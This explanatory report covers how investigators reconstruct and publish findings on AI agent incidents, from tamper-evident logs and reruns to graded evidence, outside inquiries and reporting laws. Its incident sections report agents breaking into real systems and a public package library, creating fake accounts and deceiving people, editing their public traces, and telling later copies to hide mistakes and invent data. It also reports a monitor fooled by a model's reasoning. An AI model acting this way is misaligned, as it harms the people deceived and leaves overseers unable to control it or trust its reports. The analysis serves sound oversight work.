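Vispute and Kadam have built a version of their recording system, but their paper gives only a plan for evaluating it, so it doesn't show how often the comparison catches a false report. Their method can check whether an agent's actions were consistent with its stated intention, but not the intention itself. An agent that took control of the whole machine might be able to alter the interceptor's logs, so sending them to another machine as they are written would be safer.

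There is better evidence that this kind of recording is practical. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Aegis, software that checks each tool call before it runs and stores a signed record. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes seconds to respond. The tests measured delay and the blocking of harmful calls, so they don't show how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the records.

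Aegis protects its records with a *hash chain*, in which each entry depends on the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry breaks every later link, and a digital signature makes it hard to rebuild the chain without the secret key. An intact chain, like the hash of a copied file, doesn't show that an entry was true when it was written.

### When part of the log is missing

Nian and colleagues point out that rules, like claims, can be untestable. If a company's software never records approvals, its log can't show whether an agent broke a rule requiring approval, however many other entries it contains.

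Another method identifies which agent wrote a piece of text after the names and logs have gone. As each agent writes, the system slightly shifts its choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the keys can later look for the patterns. In controlled tests with four to six agents, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of the text, counted in words and word fragments, to the right agent.

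The method did much worse in a test that removed every agent identifier, correctly identifying 21.5% to 24.5% of agents. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The comparison methods scored only 0% to 4%, which suggests that the test was harder than choosing from a short list of agents, but the method's accuracy was still too low to support an accusation against any one agent.

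The method helps only if someone built it in before the incident. It identifies who wrote a text but not who ran a command. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it can't repair an altered record or show whether an agent broke a rule.

### Invented links in a reconstruction

Investigators sometimes ask a language model to fill gaps in a log, and the model may invent a step because the story makes more sense with it. In *HunterAgent*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in reconstructions of computer attacks, where intruders often delete the logs that would reveal them.

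Their system separates suggesting a step from accepting it:

1. A language model proposes a missing step, such as a program connecting to a particular address.
2. Ordinary software rejects the proposal if it breaks fixed rules, for example by giving a port number that can't exist.
3. The software then looks for a matching identifier in another surviving record, such as a network log. If it finds one, it marks the step as confirmed.
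4. If it finds no match, it scores the step by how unusual the behaviour and its timing would be. The step can remain only as an inferred lead.
5. When the unconfirmed steps become too doubtful in total, the system stops and reports that there isn't enough evidence.

The last two rules matter because small errors compound along a chain. If each link has an independent 90% chance of being right, a chain of ten has a 35% chance of being entirely right (0.9¹⁰).

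Zhao and colleagues report that their system reduced the rate of invented links, counted per reconstructed path, from 61.5% to 6.4%. When they deleted 70% of the relevant logs, the system found fewer of the true steps, but over 84% of the steps it reported were correct. It stopped safely in 95.7% of those investigations instead of inventing a chain.

These results come from tests on logs of attacks on ordinary computers, not AI agent transcripts. An agent's reasoning lacks the strict rules that operating systems have about what can cause what. The method also needs at least one surviving independent record. Its most useful idea for agent incidents is to label inferred steps separately, which an investigator can do without special software. At a rate of 6.4%, about one reconstruction in 16 would still contain an invented link, so somebody has to check the important ones.

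### Running the agent again

An investigator can also put a copy of the agent in the situation the original faced before the incident and see what it does. Language models usually choose among likely words partly at random, so the copy may act differently each time. Running it many times shows how likely it is to act in a certain way under those conditions, but investigators can establish what the original agent did only from records made at the time.

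Suppose an investigator reruns an agent 20 times and it deletes a file in 12 of the runs. The 60% rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. The investigator then removes a misleading note from the agent's instructions, and the agent deletes the file in only two of 20 runs. The note probably makes deletion more likely, because if it had no effect, a gap this large would appear in only about two of 1,000 such comparisons. But the agent might have deleted the file for some other reason in the original incident, as it did in the two runs without the note.

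Failing to reproduce a behaviour in a few reruns is weak evidence that it never happened, because the behaviour may be rare. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, and 1,200 agents each run once, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will do it. An investigator who reruns one agent 20 times has only about a 2% chance of seeing it.

Vispute and Kadam distinguish two ways of running an agent again. A *live replay* uses real systems, which may have changed since the incident and which the agent could damage. A *mock replay* gives the agent the tool results saved from the original session. Mock replay is safer, but it can fail if the agent issues a command that wasn't in the original session, because there is no saved result to return. Messages from other agents cause the same problem, because their saved replies won't address anything new the agent says. Vispute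 and Kadam plan to test mock replay on 50 recorded incidents, mainly to compare versions of an agent, but haven't yet reported results.

The model may also have changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that a provider can update a model without telling its customers. An outside investigator may then test a different model under the same name, and there is no established way to prove which version produced an earlier answer.

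### What each level of access permits

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators' access determines what they can conclude. Their hypothetical example is an AI financial assistant that starts recommending a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction.

| Access | Who might have it | What they can examine | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The company that built the model | The model's internal values, its training data and the logs | A detailed explanation of the cause |
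| Grey-box | The financial firm using the model | Instructions, logs, tool calls and stored documents | A probable cause and a partial reconstruction |
| Black-box | A regulator | Questions, answers and their timing | What the assistant does, with low confidence about why |

The firm could find out whether someone had planted a false document in the assistant's files, but not whether someone had tampered with the model's training data, which the model's developer could check. The regulator might have to test the assistant from outside or study a substitute model. If it used a substitute, it would need to allow for the differences between that model and the assistant's own.

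The three levels in this proposed scheme are intended as rough guides, because real access is often mixed. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, could read the agents' full reasoning, which many firms using a model can't, but they could not run the main model at all, which even a regulator usually can. A report would be more informative if it listed exactly what its investigators could read, run and change than if it named one of the three levels.

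### The gap in the agent's transcript

In the invented database case, the investigator takes the job number to the company that hosts the server. The company's own job record, which neither the agent nor the operator could change, shows that the server accepted the deletion job at 02:29:52 on a connection from the agent platform. The same job number appears in the agent's transcript, so the investigator can attribute the command to the agent without relying on the transcript alone.

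The operator gave approval at about 02:29:45 by the server's clock, give or take 2 seconds. Even if the job record is off by 1 second, the agent gave the command at least 4 seconds after the approval. The 02:30:00 time in the server log is when the deletion finished.

This still doesn't show that the operator approved the deletion. The entries in the transcript are numbered, and three are missing, including the agent's request for approval. The investigator runs a copy of the agent 20 times on a test server, starting from the last entry before the gap. In 13 runs the agent names the database in its request, and in seven it asks only to "run the clean-up". The agent seems more likely than not to name the database, but the investigator can't conclude that it did so that night, so they ask the platform's owner whether it kept the original text of the request.

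The investigator also measures how reliably the platform logs its warnings. They make a test copy display 40 warnings during large deletions and film the screen. The log records 30 of them, or 75%, with a confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. The missing entry is therefore about 4 times as likely if no warning appeared as if one did, with a range of 2.5 to 7 times. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, there is still about a 20% chance that the operator saw a warning.

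## Publishing the findings and correcting them

The database investigator has much stronger evidence for some findings than for others. The order of the approval and the deletion command is fairly well established, while the evidence about the warning is mostly a gap in a log. Readers can't see that difference unless the report gives the evidence for each finding.

### Writing a finding that readers can judge

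The invented case's best-supported finding could look like this:

| Part of the finding | Entry in the database report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The operator gave an approval at least 4 seconds before the agent issued the deletion command |
| Sources | The agent platform's log for the approval, the hosting company's job record for the command, and two connection tests to match the clocks |
| Independence | Two different companies keep the two records. The operator gave the same order of events before seeing either log |
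| Confidence | Probable |
| Rival explanation | Someone reset the platform's clock twice within the hour |
| What would change it | An event near 02:30 showing that the platform's clock was then less than 38 seconds ahead |

The claim is deliberately narrow. It leaves out what the operator approved, because the agent's request is missing from the transcript. The sources exclude the operator's third statement and the agent's answers because both drew on the logs. The last row lists something specific that critics can look for.

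### Grading the evidence

A word like "probable" means little unless the report defines it. In 2002 Eoghan Casey, a specialist in digital forensics, proposed a certainty scale for digital evidence:

| Grade | State of the evidence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | It contradicts known facts | Incorrect |
| C1 | It is highly questionable | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | There is one source, with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
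| C3 | Tampering would be harder, but there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, or something doesn't fit | Possible |
| C4 | The evidence is protected against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties such as timing errors | Almost certain |
| C6 | The evidence is tamper-proof and beyond question | Certain |

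Suppose the platform's owner confirms that neither the operator nor the agent could edit its log. The investigator then grades three claims:

| Claim | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The approval came before the deletion | C4 | Supported |
| No warning appeared | C3 | Unresolved |
| The agent's admission that no approval came first | C0 | Contradicted |

The order of events doesn't reach grade C5 because only one protected record gives the time of the approval, and the company that keeps that record has an interest in showing that its customer clicked. A network log from the operator's office could raise the grade.

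Whether a warning appeared is unresolved because the answer depends on how likely a warning was before investigators checked the log. If the chance was 50%, the missing log entry lowers it to 20%. If the platform normally warns before nine deletions in ten, the missing entry lowers the chance from 90% to 69%. The report should print both results.

The case against the agent's admission is no stronger than the C4 finding it relies on. It also covers only one meaning of "without approval". The agent would still be right if the operator had approved something else.

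Casey's scale is mainly about tampering, so evidence with a high grade can still be inaccurate. For example, a Black Hawk's altimeter read 80 feet too low without anyone tampering with it. The investigator should therefore explain each grade and include any tests of the instrument.

### Correcting a published report

Three weeks after publication, the platform's owner finds the agent's original request on a backup. The investigator issues a new version and leaves the old wording where readers can see it:

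| Version | Wording of the finding | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 March | "The records do not show whether the agent's request named the database." | First publication |
| 2, 24 March | "The agent asked only to 'run the clean-up'. Its request did not name the database." | The platform's owner found the stored request |

The investigator then checks which other findings the change affects. The approval still came first, but the agent's admission now looks partly right, because nobody had approved a deletion by name. The operator also looks less careless. When the investigator reran the agent, it named the database in 13 of 20 runs, so a report that had treated this more common result as what actually happened would now be wrong.

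Keeping the old wording matters because people may already have acted on it. If the investigator replaced the text without saying so, an employer who had disciplined the operator after reading version 1 might never learn that the basis for the decision had changed.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for air accident investigation, requires a state to reopen a closed investigation if new and significant evidence becomes available. In the United States, people with a direct interest can ask the NTSB to reconsider a report, but they must present new evidence or show that a finding is wrong. This requirement keeps the board from having to reconsider a case just because someone dislikes the result.

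Annex 13 also protects witness statements and cockpit recordings. Investigators may publish only the parts relevant to their analysis. For any other use, a competent authority must decide that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm, including harm to future investigations. This limits how much superseded text a report can show. Investigators can reasonably publish every version of a finding but keep the full versions of statements in a protected file. The database report would quote the operator's first sentence about the order of events and leave out the rest.

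### Anthropic's two accounts

In 2026, AI developers published several accounts of agent incidents that they later had to revise. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

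Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out a week after the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs. It promised updates if any details changed. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that revised some of the main points:

| July account | September account |
|---|---|
| There were three incidents, the earliest in April | There were four, the earliest in January |
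| Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise | Its reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it |
| The newest model stopped once it realised its target was real | It kept attacking in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck |
| The incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment | The models' behaviour was misaligned, though proper isolation would have prevented the incidents |

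The July search relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Gathering material for METR's upcoming outside review of the incidents led Anthropic to find them in August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

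Finding all four known cases is a weak test, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Using Claude as the reviewer is also a concern. When Anthropic tested its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, they missed one of the four incidents because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Planting more test cases in the collection would give a better estimate of how many incidents the search misses.

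The change in the explanation matters more than the extra incident. In July, Anthropic treated the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The new explanation rests partly on reruns of Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model single results from the incident, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been at the time.

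This experiment is better evidence than the model's own explanation because the researchers changed one condition and observed the effect. But it doesn't establish what the model believed, and Anthropic was investigating its own product. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so outsiders can check part of the analysis.

### What the UK institute could not establish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, faced the same question in an incident it reported on 4 August. It had deliberately given an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the agent researched a real software maintainer and created fake accounts to make its code look popular. It then messaged people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code.

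AISI said it could not yet establish when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and systems. This is a good way to report an unresolved question because AISI stated the agent's actions plainly and limited the doubt to what the agent understood.

The agent also edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. It may have done this knowing that it was deceiving real people, or believing that it was in a realistic exercise. Investigators need copies of public pages because the agent under investigation may be able to rewrite them.

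### OpenAI's widening disclosures

OpenAI's account grew in stages, and outsiders supplied some of them:

| What became public | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI, on 21 July |
| Agents had compromised four accounts on four public services | OpenAI, in a later update |
| Agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring | Reuters, in early September |
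| Agents had used ten more websites to leave messages | Reuters, from six independent investigators |
| Agents had broken into RubyGems, a software library | Third parties, before OpenAI acknowledged it |
| Six other cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour | OpenAI, on 16 September |

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes the four accounts, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* covers the ten websites. OpenAI told ITPro that it was still conducting its review, was prioritizing the most serious cases, and had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident.

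OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters' reporting in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. This is a reasonable argument about severity, but if a company leaves out repeats, nobody outside it can tell how often a behaviour happened.

In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Under its new framework, any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be published, but technical staff make the decision. OpenAI said the six reports were a first set and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

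One of the six shows the risk of relying on an agent's summary of its own work. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote summaries so they could continue a task, and included instructions to hide mistakes from users. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to invent missing historical data without disclosing it. An investigator who had only the final answer would see the invented data but not the instruction to invent it.

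### Who controls an outside inquiry

An outside investigator can correct a company's account only as far as the terms of access allow. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face incident, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems, how well OpenAI investigated, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat.

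OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty passages, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

In a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, which took part in the inquiry, criticised its scope. He said that it covered a small part of events, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought that the break-in to OpenAI's systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft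 systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property.

METR had already addressed some of this in a footnote, where it wrote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in. It said these concerns had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent and promised to use what it had learned in future inquiries.

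METR's candour is useful, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the same investigators back, and they know this while they write. In aviation, by contrast, Annex 13 gives the states involved 60 days to comment on a draft report. The investigating state then either amends the report or, if the commenting state wishes, attaches the comments. The commenting state can dispute a finding publicly this way, but it has no right to have the finding deleted.

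More recent agreements give investigators more time:

| | METR at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, agreed by September | Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks, with an option to extend | Four months |
| Subject | The Hugging Face incident within fixed dates | All four Claude incidents, with transcripts from outside the incident period | Whether models could secretly work against their developer |
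| Staff | Nine researchers | Employees, who may share confidential information | People OpenAI selects |

On 16 November, OpenAI engaged four organisations, including Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

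The rule on employees is the weakest part because it gives the employer a say over which of its employees' remarks reach the public. Aviation rules, by contrast, protect statements so that witnesses will speak freely. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports critics' complaint that the terms also fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

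Investigators who are given generous access may still be unable to show readers the evidence. In November METR reported on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, after working at the company for 11 weeks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would have helped other developers speed up. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but readers have to take more of the report on trust.

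### How long disclosure takes

Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The incidents date from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the main figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time from the agent's first action to disclosure | 70 days |
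| Incidents with the root cause fully disclosed | 24% |
| Incidents with the exact model and version disclosed | 12% |

Manifold may benefit from making the problem look serious, and its ledger can't include incidents that nobody has made public. The 70 days also combine the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it took to report it. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, and it became public in September. A ledger with separate dates for the action, the discovery and the disclosure would show which delay was longer.

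Pressure to publish sooner has a drawback, as Anthropic's July account shows. Air accident investigators deal with this by issuing a preliminary report, normally within 30 days, that sets out the facts and leaves the cause for later. Anthropic could likewise have published only its list of incidents in July, without explaining what the models believed.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires both log-keeping and incident reporting, while the main US state laws on advanced AI deal with reporting.

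| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | 2 August 2026 |
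| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models must report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

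Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems but not Article 73. The postponed rules appear to include those that define a high-risk system, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027.

California's law is already in force, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer, that counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify. In the New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, US Congress member Suhas Subramanyam said that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. He wants to make it mandatory.

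Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the European logging rules don't specify which details of tool calls, memory changes or delegated work a log must contain, and that six months of logs may be too little for a slow attack. Six months can be too short for other incidents too. If Anthropic had kept its transcripts for only that long, the evidence of its January incident would have been gone by the time it looked in August.
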